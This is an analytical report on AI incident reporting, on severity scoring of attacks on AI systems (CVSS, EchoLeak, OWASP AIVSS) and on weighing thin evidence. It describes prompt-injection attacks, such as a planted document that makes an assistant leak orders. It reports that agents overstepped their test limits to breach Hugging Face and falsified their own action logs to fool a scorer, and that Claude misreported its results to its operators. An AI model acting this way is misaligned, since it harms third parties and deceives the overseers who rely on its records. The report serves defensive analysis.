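The American company Verizon developed VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, for describing incidents. Its ratings for overall impact are Insignificant, Distracting, Painful, Damaging and Catastrophic, with Unknown for cases where the impact is not known.

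VERIS ratings describe the effect on the organisation that had the incident, whereas NCISS ratings concern the country as a whole. A data leak that put a pharmacy out of business would be Catastrophic in VERIS, but it might be a low priority for the US government. Neither scale directly measures the harm to a customer when a stranger learns that they take HIV medicine.

VERIS also records an incident's status separately from its impact. One field records whether the incident is confirmed, suspected, a near miss or a false positive, and an optional field records the author's confidence in the report. A blocked attack can therefore have an impact rating of Insignificant without being labeled a false positive.

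Some information is lost when a tool converts a VERIS rating to the STIX extension's criticality. OASIS rightly converts Unknown to no score, but a reader then can't tell whether the reporter looked and couldn't determine the severity or left the question unanswered. Insignificant becomes 10, which another tool may show as Low or Minor. Those labels are close enough in meaning, but a reader can no longer tell from them whose point of view the rating takes.

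### What AI incident schemes record

The formats above cover computer incidents in general. Several other schemes are specific to AI, and two EU instruments set legal or voluntary rules for reporting. All of them collect some information about harm, but they differ more in what they collect about certainty.

| Scheme | Harm | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Its records use STIX, which has no standard severity field | STIX's optional confidence score |
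| OECD common reporting framework | Required severity and type of harm, with optional numbers | Required supporting material, but no confidence field |
| AI Incident Database | Details of harms and near harms | Human review, with some labels that separate known from possible causes |
| EU AI Act | A list of harms that count as serious | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| EU general-purpose AI code | A similar list, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | A known or reasonably suspected causal link |

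The OECD framework has 29 criteria, of which seven are compulsory. Someone who reports an incident must supply a title, a description, supporting material and details about themselves. They must also say how the AI system was involved, how severe the incident was and what type of harm it caused. Perset and colleagues chose the criteria by comparing 88 candidates from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls.

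None of the 29 criteria covers how sure the reporter is, but some would help a reader judge how confident to be in the report. The form records whether the reporter works for the AI system's developer, uses the system or was affected by the incident, which gives some indication of the reporter's access and motives. An optional criterion is a description of the steps that reproduce the incident.

The severity options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". This list combines how bad the harm is with whether it has happened. If the list were read as a ranking, a serious hazard would rank below any incident, so a flaw that could shut down a hospital would rank below a wrong answer that cost someone a few dollars.

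An unsure reporter may also choose the wrong option from the list. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, not a report of harm that might be false. The pharmacy's manager might pick it because nobody has confirmed the leak, but "incident" is probably the better choice, with a note in the description that the screenshot is the only evidence.

Perset and colleagues let countries adapt the framework, for example by making more criteria compulsory. A country could add a confidence field and still keep its records compatible with everyone else's. This would be especially useful once the OECD opens its AI Incidents Monitor to reports from the public, as it plans to do. In early 2025 the monitor took its cases from reputable news outlets. Its severity field mostly covered physical harm, with values such as injury and death, so even a well-documented privacy leak would have been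 hard to rate.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms. People review each case before it enters the database, and annotators then add details. One set of details comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in CSET's taxonomy, which covers the type of harm, the AI system, the people and organisations involved, and when and where the incident happened.

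A second taxonomy in the database covers an AI system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failures. Annotators can list a technical failure as "known" or "potential". That would suit the pharmacy, where the leak might be certain but its cause still a guess. But the distinction applies only to particular details. Human review before publication doesn't give readers a measure of how strong the evidence was, either.

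### When the law requires a report

A law has to turn a harm and some evidence into a decision to report or not. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does this for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. They must tell the national authorities about a serious incident, meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

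- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and for certain widespread breaches of the law. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

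The Act requires less evidence when the harm is a death. This makes sense because more people could die while a company waits for proof, whereas a mistaken report mostly wastes some staff time. A company can apply the rule only if it judges the severity of the incident separately from the strength of the evidence.

The Act mainly allows for doubt about cause. At the pharmacy, the doubt would be about whether the assistant exposed the orders or, say, a thief copied them from the database. Before reporting, the provider wouldn't need to establish the further claim that a planted document made the assistant expose them. The pharmacy's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system in any case, although data-protection law may still require the pharmacy to report the leak.

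The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since Article 73 covers only these systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how they can fulfil it. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. As in the Act, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report.

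The five-day limit covers the theft of a model's parameters, which may not have hurt anyone by the time the developer discovers it. The code therefore requires a report mainly because of what the thief could do next. Most near misses and hazards fall outside these legal duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers voluntary reporting channels as well as thresholds for compulsory reporting. A voluntary channel would suit the pharmacy's report of a planted document that no customer had triggered yet.

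## Severity scores applied to attacks on AI systems

A planted document does no harm until a customer triggers it, but the pharmacy still has to decide how urgently to fix the weakness it relies on. For ordinary software, that decision often starts with a CVSS score. CVSS also suits some flaws in AI products. For example, the Ray interface that accepted jobs without checking authorisation had much the same fault as the pharmacy's order page. CVSS works less well when the weakness lies in how a language model responds to text.

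### Where CVSS fits badly

An attack on a language model may work in one conversation and fail in the next. Suppose a planted document makes an assistant leak orders once in every 20 tries. CVSS 4.0 has no metric for that rate. A scorer could perhaps record under Attack Requirements that success depends on chance, but the value would be Present whether the attack worked once in 20 tries or 19 times. Even a low rate may offer little protection. If the tries are independent, an attacker who can make 50 of them at the 1-in-20 rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

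The harm also depends on the tools a model can use. An assistant that can only read help documents has little to leak. If the pharmacy adds a lookup tool, the same weakness can expose every order. If the assistant can also edit orders, an attacker could send someone's medicine to another address. An analyst can give each of these systems its own CVSS score, but a supplier that publishes one base score for the model has to assume which tools its customers will connect.

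Some harms have no obvious place in the score. Suppose a customer talks the assistant into recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller. No data has leaked, the database is unchanged and the site is still running, so a literal-minded scorer would enter None for all six impact metrics and get a score of 0. Another scorer might call the bad advice a loss of integrity and get a much higher score. Version 4.0 records the possibility of injury only in the environmental and supplemental metrics, which don't affect the base score.

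People may also disagree about whether there is a flaw. Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary text, and a planted document is ordinary text with instructions in it. The supplier could say that the model works as designed and that the pharmacy should control who can add documents. The pharmacy could reply that an assistant is broken if it follows instructions in a help page. A CVSS score can't resolve this disagreement, because scorers have to assume that the flaw exists.

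### A study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure how badly existing scoring systems fit attacks on AI. They collected eight published attacks for each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and data poisoning. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, scored every attack on CVSS, SSVC and two other scales. The researchers averaged the answers and reviewed the models' reasoning.

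Many of the answers barely varied. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed no privileges. A public demonstration existed for 53 of them, so SSVC's question about exploitation didn't distinguish the attacks either. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, partly because these systems put too much weight on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

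The results do not fully support that conclusion. The CVSS scores for the eight poisoning attacks vary considerably, from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). Similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, which the study had no independent way to measure. Averaging three answers and rounding the result also removes some variation.

The poisoning scores do support the complaint about impact. All eight attacks are rated Low for confidentiality impact, High for integrity and None for availability. Their scores differ because of how hard each attack is to carry out and whether the harm spreads to other components. An attack on language models for clinical use scored 5.9, the joint second-lowest of the eight, although it had the highest damage rating on DREAD, one of the other scales. Someone who fixed these flaws in order of CVSS score would leave the clinical one until near the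 end.

It is also unclear how far to trust AI systems to score severity. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested the method on nine known vulnerabilities, it exactly reproduced seven of the published CVSS vectors but only one of the nine sets of SSVC answers. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. The CVSS result may partly reflect memorization, since the published vectors were old enough to have been in the models' training data.

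Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that new scoring systems should cover harms such as misinformation and lost trust, and account for how often an attack works. They accept that success rates are hard to measure, and note that a jailbreak that fails once may succeed after several tries.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

Experienced scorers gave different severity ratings to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's documents and chats. According to the security firm Field Effect, an attacker could make Copilot leak this private material without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

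Microsoft and the NVD both scored the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, using CVSS version 3.1. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores, which differ on only two metrics.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

The NVD's vector is identical to the one for the pharmacy's order page. The vectors don't include the scorers' reasons for disagreeing, but both sides have a reasonable case. On Scope, one scorer might treat the documents Copilot can read as part of Copilot, and another might treat them as separate systems to which the harm has spread. An attacker who changes what Copilot does has arguably damaged its integrity, even if no document changes.

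Under the version 3.1 formula, changing only Scope would raise the NVD's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only Integrity would raise it to 8.2 instead. Both scores are still High, so EchoLeak is Critical only if a scorer agrees with Microsoft on both metrics.

Many readers will see only one of the scores. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives 7.5. A company that handles Critical flaws the same day and High ones within a week would have a different deadline depending on which page it read. For EchoLeak this made little practical difference, because customers had nothing to install.

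Microsoft's vector also includes temporal metrics, which allow a third score. They record that exploit code was unproven, that an official fix existed and that the report was confirmed. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives a temporal score of 8.1 for another Copilot flaw with the same vector, so EchoLeak's would also be 8.1. Both 8.1 and the NVD's 7.5 are rated High, but the 7.5 reflects the NVD's lower assessment of the harm, while the 8.1 reflects the fix and the lack of proven exploit code.

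SSVC still required judgment. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which keeps a history of the record, shows that CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial". CISA's current rating, dated three days later, is "total". CISA also says that attackers could automate EchoLeak but, according to GCVE, says they could not automate the second Copilot flaw, which has the same CVSS vector. There may be a good technical reason for the difference, but the yes-or-no answers don't explain it.

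### Vendors' own severity classes

Some companies have written their own severity guides for AI flaws. In November 2019, Microsoft published an AI supplement to its "bug bar", the guide its staff use to rate security bugs (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). It later announced a severity classification for AI systems with three new top-level categories, so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports in the same terms (Microsoft, 2023).

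One category, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let someone change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. The pharmacy's planted document seems to fit there, while poisoned training data would not. The distinction is useful because the two need different repairs. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit when it rates severity, so its ratings don't measure harm alone.

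0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates the severity of prompt injection as "Low to High". The range is accurate, since a prompt injection might only change a chatbot's tone or might make it hand over a customer database. But readers can learn almost nothing about an attack's severity from its class alone, so someone still has to judge each case.

The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security company PointGuard AI, is a weighted average of five metrics, each scored from 0 to 10. One of them, exploitability, ranges from a theoretical weakness to active attacks and makes up 15% of the total. Evidence of attacks could therefore raise the severity score by up to 1.5 points even if the harm stayed the same. PointGuard AI says that it deliberately favours observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases, which is the opposite of the NVD's policy of giving an undisclosed flaw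 10.0.

PointGuard AI uses "criticality" for the importance of the affected data and systems, while the STIX incident extension uses it for the severity of the whole incident. A program therefore shouldn't copy a criticality score from one into the other's field.

### How AIVSS works

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that takes the CVSS score and raises it according to what an AI agent can do. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025) describes the system as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

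OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. In its example, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database might score 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP doesn't accept version 3.1 scores, so neither EchoLeak score could be used. The scorer then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The table paraphrases the two ends of each scale and adds possible scores for the pharmacy's assistant.

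| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in production or critical systems | 0.5: it replies alone but can't change orders |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad, powerful tools | 0: its lookup tool only reads |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language directly drives its tools and plans | 1: a customer's wording triggers a lookup |
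| Context | It takes no account of its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5: it uses the customer's account |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1: its answers vary |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5: its logs are incomplete |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 1: its document store persists |
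| Identity | One fixed account | It can take on other roles while running | 0: one account |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0: it works alone |
| Self-modification | It can't change itself | It can alter its tools, or write and run code | 0: it can't change itself |

These scores add up to 4.5. Another scorer could reasonably get a different total, for instance by deciding that a document store doesn't count as memory.

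Two of the factors are somewhat questionable. An agent with read-only tools gets 0 for Tools, yet the pharmacy's assistant only had to read the orders to leak them. Non-determinism always raises the score. OWASP argues that assessors should think in terms of probability because a flaw may trigger only under certain random conditions, but the formula doesn't include that probability. An attack that works once in 20 tries can score higher than one that works every time because the agent is less predictable.

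The last two inputs are multipliers. The threat multiplier depends on exploit maturity. It is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated. The formula has two steps:

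- Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

If the flaw in the pharmacy's assistant had a base score of 7.0, a working exploit and no defences, the uplift would be 3.0 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.3, and the final score would be 8.3. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS, so both scores are High.

### From 7.1 to 9.4

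In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker sends a specially written message to a customer-facing agent. That agent passes the message to others further down the chain, which go into error states, corrupting data and stopping services. OWASP gives the flaw a base score of 7.1.

The factor sum is 8.0. The system scores 1 for autonomy, language, context, non-determinism, opacity and multi-agent interaction, and 0.5 for each of the other four factors. The calculation is then:

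- The gap between the base score and 10 is 2.9.
- The uplift is 2.9 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 2.25.
- The total is 9.3504, which rounds to 9.4.

There are no defences in the example, so the mitigation factor leaves the total unchanged. The flaw has gone from High to Critical.

The arithmetic is right, but the base score is questionable. OWASP rates Attack Complexity as High because the attacker must understand the agents' internal logic, whereas FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability. OWASP also says that the first agent isn't compromised and only passes on the message, yet the vector records a total loss of availability for that agent.

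OWASP works through an example for each of its ten main risks to AI agents, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no defences.

| Risk | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
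| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

On CVSS alone, three of the examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. On AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. The range of scores shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.9.

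Mansour Bahar and Wazan complained that the older systems barely separate one attack from another, and AIVSS pushes the scores closer together. Its uplift closes a fixed share of the gap between the base score and 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 8 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, that share is about 78%, so two flaws with base scores five points apart end up about 1.1 points apart. If a scorer enters a base score of 0 because a flaw causes no harm CVSS can measure, the formula gives 7.8, which is rated High.

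The formula may also count the same ability twice. OWASP tells scorers to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate the harm to subsequent systems, which is part of the base score. The same tools then raise the uplift. In the tool misuse example, the agent's access to internal development systems contributes to both the base score and the uplift.

The components of the score are more useful than the total. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers an assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, and the uplift of 5.0 is more than twice the base score. In such cases, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent, for example by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory, because fixing only the technical flaw would do little. A security team could follow that advice without calculating the total.

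### How evidence changes the score

The threat multiplier makes a flaw's AIVSS score depend on what people know about the flaw as well as how much harm it could do. The table shows the multiplier's effect on the scores of two invented flaws in an agent with a factor sum of 8 and no defences.

| What people know | Threat multiplier | Base score 2.0 | Base score 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known exploit | 0.50 | 5.2 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |
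| A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists | 0.97 | 8.2 (High) | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Attackers are exploiting it | 1.00 | 8.4 (High) | 9.8 (Critical) |

Demonstrating the first flaw raises its score by three points, although a successful attack would do the same harm as before. Real attacks add only another 0.2. The second flaw's score barely changes because it had little room to rise. Evidence therefore has the largest effect on the scores of flaws rated minor under CVSS, and a reader who sees 5.2 can't tell whether the agent is fairly harmless or nobody has found an exploit yet.

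Such a change may be sensible in a measure of risk, since people can copy a published attack. OWASP often calls the result a risk score, but it also sorts the scores into severity bands and recommends using the scores to decide what to fix first. Anyone who uses AIVSS should keep the base score and the threat multiplier next to the total.

If the scorer doesn't choose a threat multiplier, OWASP's default is 0.97, the value for an attack that someone has already demonstrated. OWASP gives two reasons. Attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language, so turning a demonstration into a usable attack takes little or no technical work. Attackers can also use AI agents to build a working attack from a demonstration, or even from a description of a flaw.

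The first reason is a good argument for treating a demonstration almost like a real attack, but it doesn't show that a flaw nobody has examined should count as demonstrated. The second reason comes closer to showing this, though it also undermines the 0.50. If an AI agent can build an attack from a description alone, a flaw with a published description and no known exploit should score nearly as high as one with a demonstration.

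The default also hides the fact that nobody has looked for an exploit. If the pharmacy's engineer never looks for one, the first flaw scores 8.2, the same as a flaw with a tested exploit. If the engineer looks and finds none, it scores 5.2. The lower score gives engineers a reason to check, as the equivalent rule in CVSS 4.0 does.

### What mitigation does to the score

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the part that came from CVSS. The total before this step can't exceed 10, so a flaw with strong mitigation scores at most 6.7, which is Medium, and one with partial mitigation scores at most 8.3, which is too low to be Critical.

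Strong mitigation can bring the final score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor". The supply chain example starts at 9.3, because a compromised software library lets the attacker take over the whole machine, but with strong mitigation its final score would be 6.5. The goal manipulation example would score 4.7 with the same mitigation, still more than twice its base score of 2.1.

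For the agent with a factor sum of 8 and a demonstrated attack, every flaw with strong mitigation scores between 5.2 and 6.7, which is Medium. This holds whether the flaw is trivial or gives an attacker total control. The pharmacy's engineer would have to check the base scores to see which defence's failure would be most serious.

OWASP could keep the floor by applying the mitigation factor only to the uplift, which would give the supply chain example a score of 9.6. That might look too harsh if the defences stop the attack, but the problem then is using one number for both the harm from a successful attack and the chance that the defences will prevent it.

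AIVSS assumes by default that there is no effective mitigation. OWASP argues that defences for AI agents are often incomplete, untested or easy to get around, so the scorer should have to show that they work. This seems fair, and it gives companies a reason to test their defences. But a better test report can also lower the score by a third even if the defences haven't changed.

OWASP set the lowest mitigation factor at 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from systems that behave unpredictably. It admits the number is provisional. The project's members agreed on it while designing the framework, and OWASP plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, a score of 6.7 rather than 7.0 isn't evidence that a flaw can wait.

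### How much precision the scores can bear

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank severity but do not measure how much it differs. It says not to average them and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. It considers a difference meaningful when the scores fall in different bands, such as 6.8 and 7.2.

The warning is sound, but it also applies to the formula. The ten factors are also ranks, with no measured distance between "partial" and "full", and AIVSS adds them up with equal weight. Changing one factor by half a point can change the severity band. In the memory manipulation example, raising one factor from 0.5 to 1 would raise the score from 8.9 to 9.1, which is Critical. In the goal manipulation example, lowering one factor by half a point would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7, which is Medium.

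Such disagreements are likely, because OWASP's examples don't always follow its definitions. In the memory example, an employee plants false information in a document store, and the agent gets 1 for Self-modification because it retrieves from that store. But OWASP defines a 1 as an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that only retrieves documents seems to fit a 0, which would reduce the score to 8.4. The 2026 study of an AI payment protocol found that raters usually agreed on AIVSS bands, but they had practised first.

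OWASP also surveyed the framework's contributors in December 2025, partly to check its view of the ten risks. They ranked access control violation as the most severe and put goal manipulation close to the top, but goal manipulation has the lowest score in the worked examples. Cascading failures ranked low in the survey but score 9.4 in the examples. These differences don't prove that the formula is wrong, since each example is a single scenario and the contributors were ranking broad types of risk. OWASP suggests that cascading failures ranked low because they usually follow from another failure. A survey of people who helped to write the framework is weak evidence for or against it.

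OWASP is also developing a version of SSVC for AI agents, intended for use alongside AIVSS. It would turn a score and its context into a recommended action.

OWASP provides a standard machine-readable report format with fields for the CVSS vector, the ten factors, both multipliers and the final score, so a recipient can recalculate the score and see which inputs raised it. The format has no field for confidence. If the pharmacy's engineer based every input on one customer's screenshot, the engineer could say so only in the free-text description and notes, which a program that sorts flaws by score would probably ignore.

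## Confidence when evidence about an AI attack is thin

Reports of attacks that involve AI often depend on thin evidence, such as a few trials, logs that only one company can read, that company's own account, or, in an extreme case, one customer's screenshot.

Two incidents show what conclusions thin evidence about an AI attack can support. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-backed spies had used its Claude models to break into organisations. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was testing them.

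### Missing prompts, logs and models

A model's behaviour depends on its prompt, so a report that omits the prompt leaves out part of the cause. If a pharmacy publishes only its AI assistant's reply, readers can't tell whether the customer asked about a parcel or spent an hour coaxing the assistant to reveal other people's orders.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's technical report on the breach omits the prompt its staff gave the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, partly fills the gap. According to METR, the instructions told each agent to attack its test target only through one specified vulnerability, and warned that other approaches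 would fail the test. This supports the claim that the agents disobeyed, but the exact wording still matters, because a warning about failing a test is weaker than a ban on touching other companies' computers.

Missing logs make it hard to interpret a statement that investigators found nothing. If a pharmacy says "We found no sign that other customers' orders leaked", that is reassuring if it keeps every reply for a year, but not if it deletes them each night. The statement should specify which dates and records the investigators searched. Hugging Face did something like this in its technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions "that we were able to recover".

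The model itself may also be unavailable. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal research prototype, and restricted access to it. METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access was sensible after the model had broken into another company, but it meant that METR couldn't test whether, for example, a stricter prompt would have prevented the attack. OpenAI kept the model, so someone could run those tests later.

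Suppliers often update their models, and a harmless answer from the new version should lower confidence in the original report only a little. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists reproducible vulnerability reports among MITRE's plans for AI security, but a report is reproducible only if the version it describes still exists.

### A model's own account

If the manager asks the assistant why it leaked the orders, it will produce an explanation. Unless the assistant can consult a record of the earlier conversation, that explanation is just more generated text. If it says "I followed an instruction in a help document," that is a reason to search the document store, but it doesn't prove that such an instruction caused the leak.

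Models can also misreport their actions while they work. In the espionage case, Claude told its operators that it had obtained credentials which turned out not to work, and presented public information as secret discoveries. An investigator who believed everything in Claude's notes would have overestimated the damage.

A log made at the time is better evidence, as long as the model couldn't alter it. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents' actions and reasoning. In at least 96, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find. The agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators, which matters for judging their intentions, but a false record misleads investigators whatever its purpose.

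METR also had to use AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some played down deceptive behaviour because they adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied but couldn't rule it out. METR says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, so the alternative was probably a much smaller one.

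### A developer as the only witness

The company that runs a model can often see prompts, accounts and reasoning that nobody else can. It also has an interest in how an attack is described. Admitting that criminals misused its model is embarrassing, which makes the admission more believable. But a report of a formidable AI attack also advertises the model's abilities, and may support the company's views on regulation. Because the company has reasons both to play down an attack and to exaggerate it, readers can't discount all its claims by the same amount.

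It helps to ask who else could have noticed if the claim were false. A victim can confirm a break-in from its own logs, but not what an attacker typed into someone else's chatbot.

Press coverage of an incident doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) carried the company's account on 20 July 2026, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor from the same day, has an AI-generated summary of similar claims. Counting the disclosure, the article and the database entry as three independent sources would be the mistake that Samet warned about with improbable stories that confirm each other.

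### Demonstrations and real attacks

MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, separates demonstrations from real attacks. It labels a case study an "exercise" if researchers or testers carried out the attack and an "incident" if it was a real one. It also gives each attack technique one of three maturity labels:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research setting.
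- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort ATLAS techniques by maturity. The filter helps users decide which defences to build first. By contrast, AIVSS barely distinguishes a demonstration from a real attack, with threat multipliers of 0.97 and 1.00 respectively.

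The labels apply to techniques, not individual reports. A "realized" label for indirect prompt injection makes the pharmacy's planted-document theory more plausible, but it gives no evidence about the pharmacy's own document store. A technique may also stay at "demonstrated" because victims haven't noticed or reported the attacks. Maturity also doesn't measure severity, since a feasible attack might do far more harm than a realized one.

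Laboratory results often overstate what an attacker could achieve. Suppose researchers put a malicious document directly in front of an assistant and it leaks data in 90% of trials. To attack a pharmacy's assistant, someone would first have to get the document into the pharmacy's document store, and the assistant would then have to retrieve it. If the document is in the store and the assistant retrieves it in one out of ten relevant conversations, the attack works in about 9% of relevant conversations. The researchers' 90% is still correct for the conditions they tested.

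The Hugging Face breach began as a test on OpenAI's own computers, but "incident" is the better label because Hugging Face lost data and hadn't agreed to take part. A rater would still have to decide whether an AI agent counts as an attacker if nobody told it to attack Hugging Face.

### Three successes in ten trials

Suppose the engineer plants a test document and asks the assistant ten questions, and three of the answers leak dummy records. The attack success rate in the test is 30%. The true rate, the share of answers that would leak records over a very large number of tries, could be quite different.

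A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed rate. It contains every true rate for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected result. For three successes in ten trials, it runs from about 11% to 60%.

A true rate of 60% is just inside the top of the range. At that rate, the engineer should expect six leaks, with a standard deviation of about 1.55. The three observed leaks are three fewer than expected, and the range allows a difference of up to 1.96 × 1.55, or about 3.04.

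| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Interpreting failures takes the same care. If an attack works 14% of the time, 20 attempts in a row will all fail about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A test with no successes in 20 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 14%. (The Wilson interval goes up to 16% because it allows for errors in both directions.) An attack that works one time in 20 on average has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The engineer would need 59 straight failures to rule out that rate by the same 5% standard.

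Thin evidence also affects claims that a repair worked. Suppose an attack succeeds in three of ten trials before the repair and in none of ten afterwards. If the repair did nothing and the three successes fell at random among the 20 trials, all three would land in the first ten about 11% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the engineer should run more trials before closing the case.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the trials. It assumes that the trials are independent and that the true success rate stays the same, so it doesn't cover next month's version of the model or a wording nobody tried. It can also mislead if researchers report only their best result. Suppose they try 50 wordings ten times each, and each wording has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 97% chance that at least one wording will succeed three or more times. Anyone who saw only that wording's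 results would think it worked about 30% of the time.

The "95%" describes how often the method produces a range that contains the true rate. It doesn't belong in a STIX confidence field, where a reader would take it to mean the author is 95% sure of the whole report.

### When almost every alert is false

Now suppose the pharmacy buys a detector that reads everything customers send to the assistant. It catches 95% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless inputs. One input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs:

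| | Inputs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

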